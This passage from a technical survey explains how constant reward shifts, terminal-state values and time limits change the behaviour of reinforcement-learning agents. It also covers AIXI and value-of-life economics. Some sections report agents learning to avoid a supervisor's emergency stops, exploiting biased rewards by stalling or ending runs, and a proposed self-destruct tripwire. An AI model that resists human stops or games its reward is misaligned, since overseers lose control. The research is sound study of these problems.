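or cT without a discount. If T is the same for every run, so is the gain, and it plays the part of m in the rule. The same holds for discounted runs that never end, which all gain c/(1 − γ). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the condition state by state: the constant doesn't affect which policies are optimal if all possible runs from any given state have the same length.

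Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the task never ends, but some papers leave out this condition. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023), for example, argues from the Bellman equation that adding a constant to the reward shifts the action values by a constant and so never changes the best policy. The machine's task can end, so the value of always running rises by c/(1 − γp), while the value of stopping stays at zero.

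Even in a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward can make learning harder. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) report that standard discounted methods perform much worse after such a shift, and that subtracting the average reward from each reward avoids the problem.

### When actions affect the length of the run

If T varies, adding c to every step reward raises the value of a policy by

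c · E[(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)],

or c · E[T] without a discount. The expectation is the policy's discounted lifetime, the average number of steps it lasts with later steps counting for less. For a machine that always runs at a constant hazard, it equals the effective horizon, 1/(1 − β).

Suppose an agent must choose between two jobs, and the run ends when the job does. The short job pays 4 per step for 3 steps, and the long one pays 1 per step for 10 steps. Adding a constant to every step reward gives these values:

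| Constant added | Short job, no discount | Long job, no discount | Short job, γ = 0.9 | Long job, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 15 | 20 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 18 | 30 | 16.3 | 19.5 |

The ranking of the two jobs reverses when the constant exceeds their difference in value divided by their difference in discounted lifetime. This threshold is 2/7, or about 0.29, without a discount. It rises to about 1.14 with γ = 0.9, because discounting makes the long job's extra length count for less.

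A much smaller shift changes what the agent does in the grid with two exits. At a step reward of −0.04, the agent heads for the +1 exit. Adding 0.05 to every reward makes the step reward 0.01, and the agent never leaves. The exit rewards also rise by 0.05, but this makes no difference because a run can collect an exit reward only once.

When rewards are discounted, the effect of adding a constant depends on the spread of a policy's lifetimes as well as their average. A policy that always lasts 10 steps has a discounted lifetime of 6.5 at γ = 0.9. One that lasts 1 step or 19 with equal probability has the same average length, but a discounted lifetime of 4.8. Adding a positive constant therefore favours the more predictable policy.

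### Moving the zero point

These reversals happen because adding c to every step reward leaves the terminal state's reward at zero. This zero point is the reward level that counts as equal to no longer running, so the change lowers it by c relative to the step rewards.

If the agent also receives c at every step after reaching the terminal state, adding c doesn't change its choice. In the example, the short job's rewards would then be 4, 4, 4 and seven zeros. Without a discount, adding c to all ten rewards gives 12 + 10c for the short job and 10 + 10c for the long job, so the short job is better for every c.

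A designer can get the same result with a single reward at the end. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) proved that the best policy also stays the same if the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. In a task that ends, the potential left over at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers usually ensure this by giving every terminal state a potential of zero.

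If every nonterminal state has a potential of −c/(1 − γ), the formula adds c on each ordinary step and c/(1 − γ) on the last one. The last amount equals the discounted sum of the constants the agent would have received from that step on if the run had never ended. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the short job gains 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 10. The long job also gains 10, as does a run of any other length.

An algorithm that learns rewards from people's judgements can easily get the zero point wrong. Suppose a person watches pairs of equally long clips and picks the better one, and the algorithm assumes that the person prefers the clip with the larger total reward. Adding a constant to every reward changes both totals equally, so the data can't determine the constant. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out that if the constant makes the reward for each step positive in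 a task where the agent should reach a goal, every optimal policy will avoid the goal.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a similar problem, in which an arbitrary constant decides whether ending the run is desirable. One remedy it gives is to add zero-reward steps in the terminal state to the end of each finished run. Comparisons that include those steps let the algorithm learn how the other rewards compare with zero. Another remedy is to make every run the same length. This is common practice, and the paper suggests that poor results in tasks of varying length may be part of the reason.

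### Missing probability as the chance of ending

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found a zero point that no designer had chosen. They studied the theoretical agent AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs, with simpler programs given more weight. Some of these programs stop making predictions, which leaves some probability unassigned. No algorithm can identify all of them in advance, because that would require solving the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever finish).

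AIXI therefore has to keep these hypotheses. One hypothesis might give a probability of 0.6 to a reward of 1 and 0.3 to a reward of 0, leaving 0.1 unassigned. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the hazard, the probability that no observation arrives. If none arrives, the agent has no input from which to choose its next action, so the run is over.

Missing probability is provably equivalent to a terminal state with a reward of zero. For any environment with missing probability, we can build a second one that assigns that probability to a special "death" observation, which then repeats forever with a reward of 0. These rewards add nothing to the expected return, so each policy has the same value in both environments. An agent of this kind therefore treats ending as worth exactly zero, even though its description of death doesn't specify that value.

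The sign of the rewards then determines what the agent does. Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that knows the true environment and has an action, worth 0, that is certain to end the run at once. If rewards can't be negative and some other action has a non-zero value, that value is positive, so the agent avoids ending the run. If all rewards are negative, every action that might let the run continue is worth less than 0, so the agent ends it.

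When rewards lie between 0 and 1, ending the run is the worst possible outcome. Subtracting 1 from every reward puts them between −1 and 0 and makes ending the run the best possible outcome, which can turn an agent that avoids ending the run into one that seeks it. If the environment's probabilities always added up to 1, no run would end and the subtraction would not change what the agent does.

Both theorems apply only to certain and immediate death. With non-negative rewards, an agent may still take a 90% risk of ending the run if the remaining 10% leads to a future worth more than ten times as much as the safe one. The theorems also don't cover a mix of positive and negative rewards, where the choice depends on whether the agent's best available future has a positive value.

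Martin and colleagues suggest using the effect as a safety device. A designer could give an agent only negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself once it was able to, before it became dangerous. Unlike other proposed tripwires, this wouldn't require anyone to define or detect a forbidden act. They call the proposal tentative and acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk and would need a relatively safe way to end itself. They also caution that AIXI can't be computed, so agents that people can build may behave differently.

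### Why a surviving agent comes to believe that it is safe

AIXI doesn't know its true environment, so it has to learn how likely the run is to end at each step. Any environment where the run might end has a safe twin, made by rescaling the probabilities of the agent's possible observations at each step so that they add up to 1. Rescaling keeps the relative probabilities of those observations the same but leaves no chance of the run ending.

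As in the earlier example of an uncertain hazard, survival favours the safer hypothesis. Each time the agent survives a hazard of h, the odds of the risky environment against its safe twin are multiplied by 1 − h. Only the end of the run could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't observe or learn from that. The agent applies Bayes' rule correctly, but it only sees histories in which it survived.

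Martin and colleagues also prove that, if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of the hazard on the path it follows shrinks towards zero, whatever the true hazard is. With a constant hazard no run lasts forever, so in that case the theorem describes the beliefs of agents that have survived so far by luck. At a hazard of 10% per step, about 1% of agents survive 44 steps. If the survivors started with even odds between the true environment and its safe twin, they now consider the safe twin about a hundred times as likely.

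Such an agent can badly misjudge its choices. In the earlier repair example, repairing was worth about 45 and continuing without a repair was worth about 9. An agent that has become sure it can't break down values continuing at 100 and sees the repair as a wasted step.

The agent may still believe that some actions would kill it. In one of the paper's examples, AIXI can choose between an action that is always safe and one that amounts to jumping off a cliff, and it never jumps. As long as it takes the safe action, the risky environment and its safe counterpart make the same predictions, so AIXI learns nothing about the cliff by surviving and can go on believing that a jump would be fatal. It becomes sure of its safety only by taking risks and surviving them.

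### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter work out the other interpretation mentioned earlier, which treats missing probability as ignorance. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution. The set includes a distribution for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations.

The agent ranks policies with the Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works when probabilities don't add up to 1. For bounded utilities, it equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives. The agent in effect assumes that whatever it can't predict will turn out as badly as possible.

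If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which is worth the same as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral then gives the usual value, so the two interpretations lead to the same choices. With negative rewards, they differ. Take the hypothesis with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and compare that action with one for which all the probability is missing. Over a single step, the values before and after subtracting 1 from both rewards are:

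| Action and interpretation | Rewards of 1 and 0 | Rewards of 0 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Partly predicted, missing probability as ending | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Unpredicted, missing probability as ending | 0 | 0 |
| Partly predicted, missing probability as ignorance | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Unpredicted, missing probability as ignorance | 0 | −1 |

If missing probability means the end of the run, the shift reverses the choice, but if it means ignorance, both values fall by exactly 1 and the choice stays the same. Under the ignorance interpretation, the choice also stays the same over longer periods. Every history goes on forever, so adding c to each reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every return, including the worst one. The lowest possible reward replaces zero as the baseline, and it shifts with all the other rewards.

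The result that negative rewards make AIXI seek its own death therefore depends on interpreting missing probability as death. An agent that used the Choquet integral would avoid actions with unpredictable results whether its rewards were positive or negative, so the proposed tripwire wouldn't work on it. The choice of interpretation can also change what an agent does when all rewards are positive. In Wyeth and Hutter's two-action example, where the lowest reward is 1, the risky action is worth 2/3 if missing probability means death but 4/3 under the Choquet integral, which makes it better than the safe action.

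The ignorance interpretation also has a technical advantage. If utilities are never negative and meet some further conditions, a program can approximate the Choquet value from below with ever higher estimates. The standard value generally can't be approximated this way when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability instead. They describe their analysis as exploratory.

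They also define a version of AIXI that assigns a utility directly to every history, including those that end. A designer who accepts the death interpretation can then choose the utility of ending instead of leaving it at zero.

### The value of life in economics

Economists face the same problem when they ask how much people would pay to live longer. Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, starts with a person who survives with probability p. Write a(x) for the utility of being alive and consuming x, and M for the utility of being dead. Expected utility is

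p · a(x) + (1 − p) · M.

Subtracting M from the utilities of both life and death leaves p · [a(x) − M], which keeps the ranking of gambles and makes the utility of death zero. A change of scale is sure to preserve that ranking only if it applies to both life and death. Rosen treats a whole lifetime similarly by giving every moment after death the utility M. This is equivalent to subtracting M from the utility of each living moment and adding a total that no choice can affect.

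Many economic models use the utility function x^(1 − σ)/(1 − σ), where x is consumption and σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When σ is above 1, utility is negative at every level of consumption. At σ = 2, for example, it is −1/x, which rises towards zero as consumption grows but never reaches it. If death is given a utility of zero, it is then better than life at any level of consumption.

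Pashchenko and Porapakkarm (2021), in *Value of Life and Annuity Demand*, note that many standard models of saving make being alive worth less than being dead. This usually doesn't affect the results, because nothing people do in these models changes their chance of dying. Every savings plan has the same expected lifetime, so adding a constant to the reward in each period of life would raise the value of every plan by the same amount. If people could affect how long they live, they would deliberately raise their risk of death unless the modeller made life worth having.

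The usual remedy is to add a constant b to the utility of being alive. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) does this in a model of how much a country should spend on health. With σ = 2, the utility of a year becomes b − 1/x, which is positive when consumption x is above 1/b. In the simplest version of the model, which has no discounting, lifetime utility is this amount multiplied by life expectancy. The constant therefore adds b times life expectancy, which is again c · E[T].

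A larger b makes people willing to give up more consumption for a longer life. The worth of a year of life is its utility divided by the utility of one more unit of consumption. At σ = 2 and consumption x, this equals bx² − x units of consumption. When x is well above 1/b, doubling it makes a year of life worth about four times as much. This is why, in the model, the best share of income to spend on health rises as a country gets richer.

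Hall and Jones estimate b from how much money people accept for a small increase in their risk of death, or pay for a small decrease, because b can't be estimated from ordinary spending decisions. If 1,000 people each paid $3,000 to cut their risk by one in a thousand, they would pay $3 million in total to prevent one expected death. Hall and Jones set b to match this $3 million figure for Americans aged 35 to 39 in 2000, which gives b = 26.0 in the model's units. The research they cite puts the value of preventing one death between about $2 million and $9 million. Using $5 million raises b to 42.7 and the best level of health spending in 2000 to 28% of GDP, almost double the actual share.

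People can still have a reason to seek risk when life is better than death. Rosen considers a large group of people who each own W, where the survivors share what the dead leave behind. If a fraction p survive, each survivor consumes W/p. Suppose W = 1.5, death has a utility of 0, and consuming x while alive has a utility of 1 − 1/x. If everyone survives, each person has a utility of 0.33. If only three-quarters survive, the survivors consume 2 and have a utility of 0.5, so the expected utility is 0.375, and each person would prefer the 25% risk of death. If the utility of being alive is 2 − 1/x instead, the same risk lowers expected utility from 1.33 to 1.125, so nobody would want it.

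A constant can also affect choices when nobody can change their lifetime, if people judge options by more than their average total utility. Pashchenko and Porapakkarm study annuities, which pay an income for as long as the buyer lives, using preferences that separate dislike of risk from dislike of changes over time. Raising b, the utility of being alive, widens the gap between living and dying, and annuities widen it further because they pay only the living. In their model, people who dislike risk more than they dislike changes over time therefore buy fewer annuities when b rises, and people with the opposite preferences buy more.

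## Do trained agents behave as the sums predict?

Trained agents' behaviour usually changes in the direction the sums predict. When researchers change only the reward, agents with positive rewards tend to prolong their runs, and agents with negative rewards tend to end them early. But an agent can also stand still or fall over because it never learned a policy with a larger sum. This looks the same as when the reward makes standing still or falling over the best policy, but it needs a different fix.

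### Rewards from a classifier

Imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert from recorded examples, without using the task's own reward. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D, so the agent gets more reward by acting like the expert.

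Since D lies between 0 and 1, log D is always negative. So is log(1 − D), which makes −log(1 − D) always positive. With natural logarithms, the three usual formulas give these rewards:

| Reward formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

If all runs have the same length, each formula trains the agent to match the expert, although each measures the mismatch differently. If runs can end early and the terminal state counts as zero, the sign of the reward also matters. When the agent copies the expert perfectly, the classifier cannot distinguish the two, so D is 0.5. At γ = 0.99, copying the expert forever is then worth 69 with the first formula, −69 with the second (log D) and 0 with the third. With log D, even an agent that copies the expert perfectly can gain by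 ending the run, unless the steps that end it carry a total penalty of more than 69.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the opposite bias with three states. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal, which ends the run. A looping agent goes back from the second state to the first once before finishing. The best classifier gives D = 1/2 for the first move, 2/3 for the move to the goal, and 0 for going back, which the expert never does. With −log(1 − D) as the reward and γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth 1.78 and the looping route is worth 2.44. The expert's route is worth more only if γ is below about 0.73.

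Kostrikov and colleagues also tested how much an agent could learn from the bias alone. They fixed D at 0.5, so that a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper received the same positive reward at every step until it fell. Without any examples from the expert, Hopper scored about 1,000 on the task's own reward, roughly a third of the expert's score but more than a policy trained to predict the expert's actions. The task's reward includes one point for each step the robot stays up, and a run lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still the whole time would also score about 1,000.

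An agent trained with the same formula, −log(1 − D), failed on tasks that it should finish quickly. In one, a simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks, and in a second, it had to push one block next to another. Even with 600 human demonstrations, the agent did not learn to copy them.

### A learned reward for ending

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to add the terminal state to the recorded runs of both the expert and the agent, so that the classifier scores that state too. If the expert finishes the task, the classifier learns to treat being in the terminal state as expert behaviour, and the agent is rewarded for it. If that reward is rₐ at every later step, ending the run adds γrₐ/(1 − γ) to the return. With this change, the agent quickly learned to copy the human demonstrations.

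They found training much less stable when they put the formula for the terminal value directly into the algorithm, so their agent learns that value by repeated updates. *LS-IQ* (2023), a later imitation method, does use the formula directly.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) objects that the remedy treats a run that ended because the agent finished the task the same as one that ended because the agent made finishing impossible. At γ = 0.99, a terminal reward of 1 per step adds 99 to the return in either case. The classifier can still penalise the last action before a bad ending, but that penalty may be small by comparison.

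They tested this on five grid tasks. In Empty the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it must first fetch a key and unlock a door. These two tasks end only in success. The other three can also end in failure. GoToDoor ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts. RedBlueDoors ends when the agent opens the blue door, which counts only if it has already opened the red one. DistShift ends when the agent touches either the goal or lava. The success rates were:

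| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned terminal reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the positive reward, runs always lasted until the time limit. With the constant negative reward, agents solved Empty without any information about the expert, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop losing reward. On GoToDoor they opened the nearest door, which would be red about a quarter of the time. Their success rate is 25% in the paper's text but 38% in its table. The learned terminal reward did no better there, with a success rate of 26%, as we would expect if the agent valued opening any door.

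These results support the objection, but Jena and colleagues tested their own version of the earlier method, with a different learning algorithm. Each success rate also comes from only three trained agents, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

Jena and colleagues recommend the formula in the last row, which they call a neutral reward because it can be positive or negative. Suppose each expert action earns R and every other action earns −R. An agent one step from finishing can finish and collect R, or loop forever by alternating wrong and right actions. Looping is worth −R + γR − γ²R + …, or −R/(1 + γ), so finishing is better at every γ. If wrong actions earned zero instead, looping would be worth γR/(1 − γ²), which is more than R when γ is above about 0.62.

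Their argument assumes an agent that can already imitate the expert. A beginner receives −R at almost every step, so it can gain by ending the run at once. Kostrikov and colleagues had already pointed out this problem with the neutral formula. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises the agent, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

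### Tasks where a fall ends the run

Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. Their scores for one learning algorithm, scaled so that a score near 1 means successful imitation, include:

| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
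| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| e raised to the power D | −0.01 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

In the first four tasks, a fall or similar failure ends the run, and negative rewards did very badly. In HalfCheetah and Reacher, every run has the same length, so the reward's sign shouldn't matter, and all four formulas worked. The neutral reward that did best on the grid tasks failed on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d.

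Making the reward positive was not enough either. The last formula gives at least 1 for any behaviour and at most 2.72 for perfect imitation, so an agent can earn a large share of the reward just by not falling. Wang and Li suspect that rewarding poor behaviour this much interferes with early learning. Agents trained with the formula D, which gives almost nothing for poor behaviour, scored between 0.90 and 1.11 on all six tasks.

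They conclude that the bias towards prolonging runs may be less widespread than people imagine. But most of their tasks could hardly reveal it, because a longer run is either better or impossible. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, give a more convincing explanation. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying dozens of settings. On the five tasks where runs could differ in length, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas when the terminal state counted as zero. The advantage disappeared when the classifier also judged the terminal state. They infer that much of the learning had come from the bias rather than from imitating the expert.

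The problem also occurs outside imitation learning. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) proposes deliberately assigning a low value to terminal states, whatever the other rewards are. This should discourage early failure, but it could also discourage finishing a task that ends in success.

### Time limits treated as endings

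Training programs usually reset a simulated robot after a fixed number of steps so that it experiences a variety of situations. This reset is called a time-out or truncation. After an ordinary step, many learning algorithms move their value estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s′). After a true ending, they use r alone because no reward follows. If the program treats a time-out as a true ending, it also uses r alone, even though the robot could have continued.

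An agent that can't observe the time step learns as if these resets were random breakdowns. Suppose a machine never breaks down and earns 1 per step, but the program resets it every 300 steps. One in every 300 of the agent's updates then includes an apparent breakdown, so its estimate settles where V = 1 + γ(1 − 1/300)V. At γ = 0.99, V is about 75 instead of 100.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) tested the effect on a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move earned a reward of −1, and training runs lasted three steps. For a square two moves from the larger reward, the correct value without a time limit is about 47.5, but their formula for the agent's estimate gives about 31. The estimate shrinks by about a third with every extra move, so the agent went for the nearer reward instead of the larger. When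 the program still counted the value of the next state after a time-out, the agent learned to go for the larger reward.

The correction also helped simulated robots. An agent trained on Hopper in runs of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, which had no natural end, the agent pushed a cube to one target after another. It trained in runs of 50 steps, and in tests of 1,000 steps it reached far more targets with the correction than the standard agent.

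If the deadline is part of the task, the correction is wrong, because no reward follows the deadline. The agent should be able to see how much time is left. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, a driver must reach an exit before a deadline. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so, but also a 10% chance of a crash that ends the run. The driver should wait when there is plenty of time, but overtake with one place to go and one step left, because that gives an 80% chance of arriving instead of 50%. An agent that can't see the clock has to follow the same rule however much time is left.

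On Hopper with a limit of 300 steps, an agent that received the time remaining as an input learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained some extra distance, and the episode ended before the fall could reduce the return. The policy is optimal for a 300-step episode but would be a bad one for a robot that has to keep going.

Robotics researchers now often make the distinction explicit. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) and *PROOF* (2026), which train legged robots, including four-legged ones, both treat time limits as truncations and falls as failures. In *PROOF*, a run times out after 20 seconds (1,000 steps) and fails if the robot tips over too far or its body hits something.

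The opposite mistake is to leave out true endings. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents that learn which future states usually follow an action. If they learn only from the futures they experienced, they ignore the probability that the run ended first and so overestimate the value of risky actions. AIXI's safe twin, described earlier, similarly uses rescaling to remove the chance of ending. In the paper's navigation and walking tasks, restoring the missing probability improved both survival and success. The revised method still doesn't fully correct for time limits.

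### Emergency stops

A person supervising a robot may stop it when it behaves badly. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, used a simulated lunar lander to test whether such a stop should count as an ending. They started with an existing policy and set the extra reward for further training to zero, whether or not a stop occurred, so the agent should have kept its policy. But when the program marked stops as endings, the agent learned to avoid being stopped and its success rate fell sharply.

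Pronovost and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss of all later rewards, so they treat a stop as a truncation with a penalty of 1. The update after a stop becomes −1 + γV(s′) instead of −1, so the agent still has a reason to avoid stops but doesn't have to put avoiding them above everything else.

An earlier method rewards the agent only for avoiding stops. In one test of this method, the supervisor stopped the lander if it descended too fast near the ground. A policy that lands gently and one that never goes near the ground both avoid every penalty, so the reward doesn't favour either. The agent learned to stay away from the ground. Adding an incentive to stay close to the original policy made landing the better option, and the new agent landed successfully.

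### A bad reward or a failure to learn

A designer can check whether a reward is causing bad behaviour by calculating the returns of the intended behaviour and of what the agent actually does, using the same reward, discount and treatment of episode endings as in training. If the bad behaviour has the higher return, the designer should change the reward, the discount or the treatment of endings. If the intended behaviour has the higher return, the agent failed to find it or learned the wrong values.

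One of Pardo and colleagues' agents failed to learn the best policy. It had no discount and could not observe the time remaining, and it kept Hopper standing in place and collected the bonus for staying up. Hopping forward earns that bonus plus a reward for speed. Another agent with the same rewards could observe the time remaining, and it learned to hop. The failure came from inconsistent value estimates near the time limit, which removing the bonus would not have corrected.

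Changing the learning algorithm is another test, because the best policy stays the same. On BipedalWalker, Wang and Li found that the neutral reward worked very well with the algorithm TD3 but poorly with PPO, while log D failed with both. A failure with both algorithms is more likely to come from the reward, although two algorithms can share a weakness.

### Survival bonuses for walking robots

Many walking robots still receive a survival bonus. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains a robot from human movements, adds a constant bonus to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive. *GeCCo* (2025) gives a legged robot a bonus with a weight of 10 for staying alive, but ends the run if the robot makes no progress for 8 seconds, which limits how much bonus it can collect by standing still.

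Penalties for clumsy movement can make falling yield a higher return than walking if there is too little positive reward to offset them. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent ran training experiments on a four-legged robot. When it set the penalties high, the robot made no progress and every run ended with its body hitting the ground. Moderate penalties led to some of the best results. We would expect the falls if each step had a negative total reward, because falling ends the run, but high penalties can also stop a robot from trying the movements it needs to learn. Calculating the return of a good walk under the high penalties would show which explanation is right.

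A robot that avoids falling may also become too cautious. When its main reward was for following a speed command, the robot in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) stopped in front of difficult obstacles and never learned to cross them. To see how this can happen, suppose that standing still is worth 50, a successful crossing is worth 100 and a fall is worth nothing. A beginner that succeeds in 10% of attempts gets 10 on average by trying, so it does better by standing still. With practice, it might succeed 95% of the time and average 95, which is better than standing still, but an agent that always stands still never gets that practice.

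*Light-Loco-Parkour* adds a bonus for moving at close to the commanded speed, which makes waiting less attractive. Also, when the robot tips more than 63 degrees from upright, the run ends with probability 0.01 at each step instead of immediately. A robot that needs 20 steps to recover has about an 82% chance of doing so before the run ends, so it can learn from its mistakes.

Ending a run when the robot falls also saves computing time, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions. But the rule excludes some solutions. When Batra and colleagues removed it in 2024 and searched for as many different ways of moving as possible, a simulated humanoid learned to move forward without using its feet.

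Falling can be part of the best policy when nothing after the fall counts toward the reward. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to reach a target as soon as possible. It threw itself at the target at full speed and collapsed on arrival. When the goal was instead to stay at the target for a period of time, it slowed down and kept its balance. A four-legged robot with the original goal overshot the target and came back, because it was stable enough to move at high speed without falling.

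### Step penalties for language models

The same sums apply to a language model that works on a task in steps and can give up at any time. Suppose it earns 1 for a correct answer, loses c for each step and gets nothing for giving up. Without a discount, an attempt that takes 20 steps and succeeds with probability 0.3 is worth 0.3 − 20c, so giving up at once is better when c is above 0.015. A penalty on the length of the answer works the same way, with words or parts of words in place of steps.

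Early in training, the model might succeed only 2% of the time, so giving up would be better whenever c is above 0.001. A penalty of 0.005 would therefore be small enough once the model is trained, but early on it could teach the model to give up before it improves. A designer could avoid this by adding the penalty only after the model has learned to solve the task.

A discount favors shorter runs but doesn't make giving up better than trying. With γ = 0.99 and no step penalty, the 20-step attempt is worth 0.3 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.245, while giving up is worth 0. But a one-step guess that is right 26% of the time is worth about 0.257, so guessing has the higher expected return. A trained model may still choose differently if it has learned the wrong values or rarely tries one of the options.

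## If rewards can grow without limit, do tiny probabilities decide everything?

Tiny probabilities can decide everything for an agent that maximises expected value. If possible rewards have no upper limit, some reward is always large enough to make up for a tiny probability, so the agent should give up any certain reward for a tiny chance of a large enough one. A limit on total value prevents this, and ignoring small probabilities can too, but both lead to other choices that are hard to accept.

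### The St. Petersburg game

Suppose the machine has a one-half chance of surviving each step, and its step reward starts at 1 and doubles every time. The chance of reaching a step halves as the reward doubles, so without a discount every step adds the same amount to the expected return:

1 + ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum is infinite because the rewards grow just fast enough to keep the terms from shrinking. Yet half of all runs yield only 1, and fewer than one in 1,000 yield more than 1,023.

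A run of n steps pays 2ⁿ − 1, one unit less than n tosses in the St. Petersburg game, which *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) credits to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. In this game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. The chance of this is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible number of tosses adds 1 to the expected prize.

If the prizes are money, the usual answer is that extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot. If the utility of a prize is its logarithm to base 2, the game's expected utility is 2, the same as a certain prize of 4. But prizes of 2 to the power 2ⁿ make the expected utility infinite again. For any utility function without an upper limit, some set of prizes will do the same. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces this observation back at least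 to Karl Menger in 1934.

Ignoring unlikely prizes gives the game a finite value, but that value depends on the cut-off. Someone who ignores every prize with a probability below one in 1,000 keeps nine terms and values the game at 9. With a cut-off of one in a million the value is 19, and with one in a trillion it is 39. For a machine with the same survival chance and a constant reward of 1, ignoring every reward after the ninth step lowers the value only from 2 to 1.996.

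A limit on the prize also makes the value finite. If the casino can pay no more than 2²⁰, or about a million, the game is worth 21.

### The Lifespan Dilemma

The St. Petersburg game has infinitely many possible prizes, but a finite series of trades can cause similar trouble. *The Lifespan Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009) starts with a person who has an 80% chance of living for 10^(10 billion) years and a 20% chance of dying within an hour. For a penny, the person can increase the possible lifespan from L years to 10^L years, while the chance of survival falls from 80% to 79.99992%. More trades of the same kind follow, for free.

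Each trade multiplies the chance of survival by 0.999999, so it is worthwhile if it raises the value of surviving by more than about one part in a million. These trades raise it by far more, even for someone whose utility is the logarithm of their lifespan. In the first trade, the logarithm rises from 10^10 to 10^(10^10).

A single trade barely affects the chance of survival, but about 693,000 trades halve it. After 4.4 million trades the chance is 1%, and after about 2.3 billion it is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The person is then almost certain to die within the hour, even though every trade looked like an excellent bargain. If they pay another penny to get the original 80% chance back, they have spent two cents to end up where they started.

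Yudkowsky credits the underlying argument to Wei Dai, who pointed out that if the utility of a longer life has no limit, a person would be willing to swap the 80% chance directly for a tiny chance of a long enough life. Splitting the swap into small trades makes it harder to refuse, because anyone who rejects the final gamble has to reject some particular trade along the way. Yudkowsky accepts similar conclusions in other cases but admits this one confuses him.

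### Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a stranger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to use magic to repay him with an enormous reward. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) writes a sequel in which Pascal values his wallet and a day of happy life at 1 each. Pascal thinks there is a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the stranger is honest, and the stranger offers 10¹⁸ happy days. The offer has an expected value of 100, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

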